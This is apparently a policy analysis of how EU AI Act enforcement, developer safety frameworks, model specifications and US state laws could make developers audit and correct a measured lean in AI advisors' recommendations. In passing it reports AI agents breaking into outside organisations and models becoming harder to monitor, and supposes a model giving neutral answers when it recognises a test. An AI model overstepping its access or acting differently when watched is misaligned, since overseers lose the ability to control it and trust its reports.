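A deliberate scheme could meet all of Article 5's conditions. Suppose a company that sells AI courses builds a careers chatbot on someone else's model and secretly instructs it to recommend those courses and invent job-placement figures. Hundreds of school-leavers then borrow €20,000 each for training that doesn't lead to a job. Article 5 would probably prohibit that chatbot, even though the Code would require nothing of the company that built it.

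## What could the European AI Office do with an audit finding?

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and require changes. It could ask a developer about the 60% finding without much difficulty. Making the developer correct the lean would be much harder, because that requires evidence of a serious systemic risk, and a ten-point lean in software advice probably isn't one. The Office could also lawfully ignore the finding, no matter who sent it.

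The AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules against some older models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor.

### From a conversation to a recall

The Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. An official might ask OpenAI whether it had seen the finding and how it checks its own advice. OpenAI could decline to answer, but it would know that the Office might then use its formal powers.

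The next step is a formal request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask for a developer's safety documents and anything else it needs to assess compliance, without having to show that a systemic risk exists. The Office could ask whether the developer considered the finding when it identified its risks, as the Code requires, and could demand the system prompt and any internal tests for bias. Each question must relate to a duty under the Act. For example, the Office could ask how many people seek career advice, because the answer helps show how far a risk could spread.

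If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

The procedural rules for these tests are now final. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Testers could remove the system prompt, repeat the benefits-office questions and see whether the lean disappears. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging where necessary to protect the test. Without logs, the developer couldn't recognise the questions or train its next model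 on them.

The last step is to require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

- The Commission can require a developer to meet its general duties, such as documenting its model and respecting copyright.
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.
- It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate".

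The Office would therefore have to evaluate the model before it could order the developer to reduce a lean, no matter how good a university's test was. It couldn't avoid this step by ordering the developer to redo its risk assessment as a general duty, because the part of Article 93 that covers general duties leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The text sets fewer conditions for withdrawing a model than for requiring a fix, but withdrawing one over a ten-point lean would plainly be disproportionate.

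### What a developer could have to pay

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same maximum to breaking the rules, refusing or falsifying information, denying access to a model and ignoring a required measure. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the Act contains no lower tier. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for either.

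To fine the developer, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

The Commission is unlikely to fine a developer for the lean itself, because it would have to prove that the developer had negligently failed to assess a systemic risk. The size of the fine must also reflect how serious the failure was. It could more realistically fine the developer for a misleading answer. If the developer's own tests had shown an eight-point lean but it told the Office that it had found none, the Commission could fine it for that answer without deciding whether the lean was a systemic risk. An audit finding therefore has some indirect force, since a developer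 formally asked about it has good reason to answer truthfully.

### How an outside finding gets in

An auditor has several ways to bring a finding to the Office's attention. None of them obliges the Office to investigate.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What the Office must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think that an AI system breaks the Act | Take the complaint into account |
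| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | A reasoned case that the model's developer broke its duties | Examine the complaint, with no deadline |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the Scientific Panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | Nothing; it "may" use its powers |
| The Office's own monitoring | The Office | No formal threshold | Nothing |

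A university couldn't use the European Commission's public *AI Act complaints tool* to argue that OpenAI had failed to assess a lean as a systemic risk. The tool accepts complaints only about AI systems, such as the finished ChatGPT product, and excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for the underlying models. The university could argue that ChatGPT breaks the ban on manipulative systems, but the 60% finding doesn't meet that ban's conditions. According to the extract of the Act published by Springlex (2024), authorities must take complaints into account in their market surveillance, which is a much weaker requirement than a duty to investigate.

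A complaint that did show a breach could lead to strong enforcement. This summer's amendments to the Act let the Office carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties for AI systems built on a developer's own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The daily penalty can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The Commission planned to adopt procedural rules for these cases by the end of 2026.

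The channel for downstream providers does cover the model duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies such as a careers website that runs on OpenAI's model. The website would have to identify itself, name the provisions it believes the developer broke and explain why. If the Commission opened proceedings because of the complaint, it would have to let the website comment before dropping them.

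A small company might hesitate to accuse its main supplier. PPC Land notes that the developer can see the complaint file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the case. A university could file its own complaint instead if it qualified as a downstream provider. It might qualify by offering its students a careers chatbot built on the model, but it would have to persuade the Office.

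The third route is an alert from the Scientific Panel, which advises the Office and national authorities. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June for two-year terms, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 would have to vote for it.

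Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, which a well-designed audit could supply. But the risk must be concrete and exist at EU level. A ten-point lean in one benefits-office test would be weak evidence of an EU-level risk, while similar leans in careers, course and software advice across several languages would be stronger evidence. Because the condition refers to a "risk" rather than a "systemic risk", the panel might have slightly more room than a developer applying the Code, but the evaluation that followed would still have to concern a systemic risk.

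The panel can also act without issuing an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the Chair to have a thematic hearing arranged if at least three members request it. These hearings gather evidence from stakeholders, so the university might be able to present its results at one. The member leading a task can also ask the Office to request information from a developer, with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Members can start work on an alert themselves, but under the rules they seem to be paid only for tasks the Office has requested.

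For most researchers, the simplest route is probably to publish the finding and send it to the Office. The European Commission's *Recital 162* states that the Office should be able to investigate on its own initiative, so it doesn't need a formal complaint to start. An employee who knew the developer had told its model to favour AI services could report this anonymously through the Office's whistleblower tool.

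### Making a yearly retest binding

A developer can avoid a long dispute by offering to fix the problem. If it does so during formal talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules. A developer might well prefer committing to a cheap yearly test over arguing in public about whether its chatbot misleads people.

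A commitment to retest for lean could have terms like these:

- An independent evaluator tests every flagship model available in the EU once a year and within 60 days of a new release.
- The evaluator chooses the questions, keeps them secret and makes at least 1,530 independent comparisons per product.
- The developer provides automated access to the consumer app, so that nobody has to type thousands of questions by hand.
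- If the test shows a lean above the agreed limit, the developer corrects it within 90 days and pays for another test.
- The evaluator publishes the full results each time.

The promise to correct the lean is necessary because Article 93 covers commitments to reduce a risk, and measuring a lean doesn't reduce it.

The limit also needs careful wording. Suppose the developer agrees that its advisor should pick the AI-run option no more than 55% of the time. With 1,530 comparisons, the margin of error is:

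1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,530) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

If any result above 55% counted as a failure, an advisor whose true rate was exactly 55% would fail about half its tests by chance. A trigger of 57.5% would be fairer. An advisor at 55% would then fail only about 2.5% of its tests, while one that still picked the AI-run option 60% of the time would fail about 98%. A result below 42.5% should also count as a failure, so that the developer doesn't simply train its model to recommend staff.

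If the developer broke its commitment, the Commission could reopen the case. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine the developer immediately. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested", but doesn't specifically mention commitments that a developer offered. The Commission might have to prove the original breach before imposing a fine, which would make skipping a test less risky for the developer than the word "binding" suggests.

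The Commission also can't demand a commitment from the developer, which has little reason to offer one unless it fears a worse outcome. A ten-point lean might not be enough to make it fear one. The retest is more likely to be a small part of a settlement over something more serious, such as poor monitoring of how people use the model.

### What the Office has asked about so far

The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their safety duties. In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple request" but can't answer it falsely. The Office may be following the same practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request as the step that exposes a company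 to a fine for not answering, although Article 101 doesn't distinguish between first and second requests.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She didn't name the companies. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 firms.

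The questions about outside evaluators and monitoring could help a lean audit, even though the Office probably didn't have leans in mind. The answers may show whether any developer lets outsiders test the everyday advice its AI gives, and whether the developer would notice if that advice changed.

Since then, security incidents have dominated the Office's work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

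In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two incidents as the first test of the rules. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. It isn't clear whether these were new requests or the August ones. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models that escape a developer's testing environment. If it's uncertain whether the Act applies to a hack, a lean in careers advice is unlikely to be an early test case.

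The latest known step came in November, when the Commission asked both companies for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and, if needed, removal from the market.

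None of these accounts mentions harmful manipulation, the systemic risk closest to a lean. The requests themselves aren't public, so some may cover it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does list it among the dangers developers must address, and a 2025 tender for outside help with safety testing, worth about €9 million, had a separate lot for it. Tests for harmful manipulation may still miss an unprompted lean.

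The Commission doesn't seem to have formally evaluated a model, required a change or fined anyone under these rules yet, but four months is a short time. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year, as Christoph notes.

### Could the Office run the audit itself?

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit has to deal with hacking, weapons and loss of control as well as manipulation. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

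Auditing the advisors' lean would take very few staff. One person could prepare the questions in about five months, and each round of responses would cost little. The main difficulty is keeping the audit a priority. Managers who have to choose between investigating an escaped agent and repeating last year's careers questions will choose the agent, and a recurring audit loses much of its value when someone skips a round.

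The Office could hire a contractor to keep to the schedule. For formal evaluations, it can pick experts from a standing list, from the Scientific Panel or through ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, which would exclude or delay many of the firms that now test models. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before, which might be a sensible check on cosy relationships but makes it harder to use the same contractor every year. The Office would do better to keep the method and the question bank itself, so that a new contractor could produce comparable results.

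The Office has an adequate legal basis for testing public products. Article 89, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, lets it take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether developers comply with the Act and follow the codes they have signed. The Office could run the benefits-office test under that article without consulting the Board or demanding special access, but the test would have to serve the Act's purposes. It could probably justify checking whether advisors covertly steer large numbers of people, since that concerns manipulation, but it might not be able to justify checking whether chatbots are fair to staff-run benefits offices.

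A bigger problem is that neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, and the rules protect developers' business secrets. The Office could use an unpublished finding in talks with a developer, but school-leavers and benefits managers would learn nothing from it, and outsiders couldn't check whether the lean had shrunk.

The Office also promotes AI, so it has a conflict of interest, as the UK and US governments do. Its Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, supports its work on "innovation and adoption" as well as on testing models. Most of the popular AI advisors are American, which could tempt the Office to treat them more harshly than France's Mistral. Testing every product above a certain number of EU users would reduce that temptation.

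It would be more practical for the Office to pay an outside body to run the audit and publish every result, then use its own powers to get the answers that only developers can give. If the 60% rose to 65% after a new release, an official could send an Article 91 request the same week, asking what had changed and whether the developer had known about the increase.

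## Do safety frameworks and US state laws oblige a developer to correct a lean?

No leading developer's safety framework seems to oblige it to correct a ten-point lean. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and New York will be able to from January 2027, but both laws are about catastrophes. If a developer added a lean test to its framework, a state might be able to enforce that commitment until the developer changed the framework.

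### From a threshold to a response

A safety framework combines a risk category, a threshold, a test and a promised response. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the highest threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks without human help. OpenAI tests whether a new model has reached a threshold. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added enough safeguards.

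Thresholds sometimes prompt action. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI told the public the day after it reached that conclusion. A lean can't prompt a similar response unless a framework has a category and a threshold that cover it.

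### Is manipulation a tracked risk?

The category in safety frameworks closest to a lean is harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for it, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including those of Meta and xAI.

| Developer | Does it track manipulation or persuasion? | Threshold |
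|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in the framework it wrote to meet legal duties; no, in its Preparedness Framework since April 2025 | None published |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as a form of misuse | The model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm |
| Anthropic | Not in its voluntary policy | None |
| Meta (2025 framework) | No; it covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | None |
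| xAI (2025 framework) | No, but it tracks lying | The model must lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test |

None of these documents has a threshold for biased advice. Even xAI's honesty test, the only test in the table that measures a propensity, would miss most leans. It checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, and a model can overrate software without contradicting itself.

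Google introduced its manipulation level in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. The level covers people misusing a highly manipulative model, but an advisor can lean without anyone misusing it. Google considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its thresholds, so the 60% finding alone wouldn't delay a release. Google also has lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. They cover weapons and misaligned models but not manipulation, where a lower level might have been a reasonable way to cover a lean. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

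OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The highest risk level for persuasion, quoted in part in Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

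Experts disagreed about the change. One told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher thought it reasonable to rely on the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. That is a fair point about persuasion, which researchers usually measure with human volunteers, but it doesn't apply to the benefits-office test, which needs only matched questions and the model.

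OpenAI's newer legal framework, which is also the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, covers manipulation again. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI's summary contains none, though the full version might. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A company looking for such campaigns could easily miss a slanted answer to a benefits manager's honest question.

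Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For misaligned AI, it recommends that the industry provide, among other things, evidence that models have no propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". But Anthropic is concerned here with sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. The company leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

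### What model specifications promise

OpenAI handles persuasion through its Model Spec, which is a fairly good place to address leans because a model specification deals with everyday answers. The table compares the 2025 editions of the Model Spec with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Take an objective point of view by default | Be even-handed and give balanced information on contested political questions |
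| The user's interests | Don't steer users toward an agenda of the model's own, including by selective emphasis | Serve people's real interests, and don't influence them in ways Claude wouldn't want to disclose |
| Dependence on AI | Support users' ties to other people | Avoid kinds of reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection |
| The developer's products | Don't pursue sales for OpenAI or other providers of language models as a goal | Judge Anthropic's products as candidly as anyone else's |

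These promises are much closer to what a lean audit would check than anything in the frameworks. Anthropic justifies them by saying that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This resembles the case for auditing popular advisors.

An auditor could test the promises about products directly. If Claude chose benefits software built on Claude over equally good software built on Gemini 60% of the time, that result would be hard to reconcile with the promise to judge Anthropic's products as candidly as anyone else's.

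A general tilt toward AI is harder to call a breach. OpenAI rules out sales as a goal for its models, but a model that learned to favor software from its training text may have no such goal. The auditor would do better to rely on the promise about users' interests and check whether the advice fits users' stated aims.

Neither document sets a numerical limit for a lean or a deadline for correcting one. A consumer-protection agency might treat a broken promise as deception, but the specification gives an outside auditor no way to demand a correction.

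### How developers test for even-handedness

Developers already run tests of this kind for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help with opposing views, such as an essay defending one party's health policy and an essay defending the other's. A Claude model compared the two answers for quality and willingness to help.

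In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it graded its rivals with its own model, although two of them scored higher than Claude. It published the method, so others could repeat the test.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from five political positions, and a model graded each answer for five kinds of bias, such as covering one side more fully than the other. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, a figure that is low partly because most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics.

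Anthropic's design would be easier to adapt to detect leans because it compares answers in pairs, and a grader who sees one answer at a time can't spot a lean. But Anthropic would need to score which option the model recommends rather than how well it helps each side.

In research announced in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured how well models manipulate people and how readily they try. It randomly assigned participants to a group without AI, a group with "non-explicit steering" or a group with "explicit steering". A test of ordinary advice would also need a group whose AI had no steering at all.

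All of these tests are voluntary. A developer can change the questions, stop testing or keep a bad result to itself.

### What California and New York require

State law makes some of this compulsory, but only for catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework, and publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model.

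New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording. Under both laws, a large developer can face a penalty if it:

- fails to publish a required document;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

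California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a university that found a lean could not.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act makes a developer test the everyday advice its AI gives. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers with more immediate ones such as bias and misinformation. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* similarly contrasts the RAISE Act with state laws on bias or consumer deception.

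### Could a lean ever count as catastrophic?

California and New York define catastrophic risk in much the same way as Illinois: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

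Losses from the benefits-office lean would be unlikely to reach even the dollar threshold. At the earlier example's average loss of $15,000, about 67,000 offices would have to follow the leaning advisor, or nearly three-quarters of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States. As under the Illinois law, the losses would also be spread over separate purchases, although an attorney general could call the software update that introduced the lean a single incident.

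The required conduct is an even bigger obstacle. "Theft" includes theft by false pretence, which requires a knowing lie and an intent to defraud. A prosecutor might try to apply this to an advisor that lied to sell its developer's products. But an advisor that too often picks one of two equally good services has neither knowingly lied nor intended to defraud, and the manager who signs the contract provides human oversight.

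Crisis advice comes closer to being covered by these laws. Suppose a model that leans toward nuclear use recommends a strike, and a foreign government follows the advice. The deaths would far exceed 50, and a lawyer could argue that the model gave expert-level help with releasing a nuclear weapon. The developer would reply that recommending a strike isn't the same as helping to carry it out. If the US government followed the advice, the exemption for its lawful activity could apply.

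A model might also hide its lean by giving neutral answers whenever it recognised a test. Both laws treat some cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents, which the developer must report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. But the deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and hiding a preference for benefits software wouldn't normally do that.

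The definitions could change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers it covers. New York gives its regulator broader powers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of these models and can recommend changes to the law. The office could use the report to publicise a serious lean, but it would need the legislature to redefine catastrophic risk.

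Both laws may also face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Would a promise to test for leans be binding?

If a developer added a yearly lean test to its framework and then skipped it, an attorney general could point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without limiting this to particular promises. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would make developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with monetary penalties for breaking them.

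The developer's lawyers would argue that a promise about careers advice isn't part of the framework, even if it appears in the same document, because both laws define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The argument is strong, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

OpenAI's legal framework covers both catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, under EU law. If the whole document binds OpenAI in California, the state's attorney general could enforce its promises about manipulation. So far, those promises are too vague for this to make much difference.

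A developer could settle the question by explaining why the lean test helps it assess catastrophic risk. An unexplained preference in a model's advice is weak evidence that training has produced a goal the developer didn't intend, and such a goal could matter a great deal in a more autonomous system. A ten-point lean in software advice isn't itself a catastrophe, but this explanation would make the test one of the protocols for assessing loss of control, so skipping it would be much easier to call a violation.

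The document that contains the promise also matters. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its voluntary policy. Its summary of the compliance framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond its legal duties. A developer could put its lean test in a voluntary policy, get credit for it and argue that no state could enforce it.

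If the promise were binding, the penalty would be large enough to make the developer run the test. A round of questions for three products costs about $1,230 at the earlier prices, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million. But a fix that required a new model could cost far more than that, so the penalty might not be enough to make the developer correct the lean.

### What happens when a developer changes its mind

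Developers revise their frameworks often. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic said that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models. Critics can reasonably reply that a safety promise offers little protection if a company can drop it because of competition.

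That reasoning barely applies to a lean, because a developer that corrects its careers advice doesn't fall behind in building better models. It might lose some sales if its advisor had been recommending its own products, but that is a poor reason to keep the lean.

By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions, five of them that year. Some changes strengthened it. In April, for example, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which advises on the policy, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. A promise to test for leans could be revised just as often as the rest of the policy.

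State law does little to stop a developer from withdrawing a promise. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and neither law sets a standard for the justification. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon transparency practices "quietly", but they can still drop their own promises if they publish the change and a justification.

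Suppose a framework gives the developer 90 days to correct a lean, and the developer deletes that promise on day 60. It then has until day 90 to publish the change and its reasons, and by then the promise may no longer apply. The state could still penalise violations from before the change, but the developer would not yet have missed the correction deadline when it deleted the promise.

The 30-day rule also applies only to the framework the law requires. If Anthropic's voluntary policy isn't part of that framework, SB 53 didn't require the company to justify dropping its pause commitment, although the company chose to give a justification.

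### A clause that would make the 60% finding count

A developer could close most of these gaps with a well-drafted clause. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers public-domain wording for developers covered by the EU Code and SB 53. It lists bias among the propensities that a developer considers, and calls for a full risk assessment when a model's propensities materially change. A clause on leans could be more specific:

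1. We treat an unexplained tilt in our models' advice as possible evidence of a goal we did not intend. We test for it as part of our assessment of loss of control.
2. This clause applies when we or an independent evaluator give a released model at least 1,000 independent choices between equally good options, and it picks the options with one label more than 57.5% or less than 42.5% of the time.
3. Within 15 days of receiving the result, we will publish it with the model version, the method and any objections we have. If we dispute it, a second independent evaluator will repeat the test within 30 days, and we will accept the outcome.
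4. Within 90 days of receiving the original result, we will correct any confirmed tilt in the consumer app and the API.
5. Within 30 days of the correction, an independent evaluator will repeat the test in both, using new questions, and publish the result. If the model fails, we will display a warning beside this kind of advice until it passes.
6. We will give 90 days' public notice before weakening or removing this clause. The old wording will continue to apply to any result we have already received.

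The 60% finding would trigger the clause, which uses the same limits as the EU commitment sketched earlier. With 1,000 choices, a neutral advisor would have about a two-in-a-million chance of triggering it by luck. An advisor that really picked the AI-run option 60% of the time would trigger it in about 95% of tests, so a developer that made no correction would have only about a 5% chance of passing the retest.

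The first point gives a state its best argument that the clause is part of the framework. The last one guards against a sudden reversal, because a developer that deleted the clause without the promised notice would violate its duty to comply with its own framework. A developer could still delete it and risk the penalty, which in California would be at most $1 million for a single violation.

No state can make a developer adopt this clause under present laws. Some developers might accept it because it would require little of them and would support what they already promise in their model specifications. A developer that suspected its advisor of leaning heavily toward the developer's own products would have the most reason to refuse.

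## Which audit rules have changed what the audited firms do?

No government seems to require audits that check AI advice for lean, but several have tried something similar. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, the EU requires audits of the largest online platforms, and US federal agencies ask that the language models they buy be neutral. US housing officials have used matched applicants to look for discrimination since the 1970s. Only the housing tests come with evidence, which is correlational, that firms behaved better where enforcement was stronger.

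### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

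The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 only has to publish the figure. Employers that skip the audit or the notice risk a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

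For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job-seeker might. They found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13.

This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't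 tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

At least one employer changed its hiring practices to comply. It told the researchers that it had chosen not to use automated tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants no longer faced the tools, but nobody learned whether the tools were biased.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well recommend this, because a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in court. The penalty for one violation lasting a year is at most $547,500 ($1,500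 × 365), and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Later audits reported less favorable results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. Many of the audits were also poorly done. One auditor tested a tool on made-up applicants with randomly generated scores.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex, and all of them were women. The women's selection rate would be 40/150 (27%) if none of the 50 were selected and 90/150 (60%) if all of them were, so their impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That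 share fell to 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. The benefits-office test avoids this problem because the auditor writes both options, so no information about them is missing.

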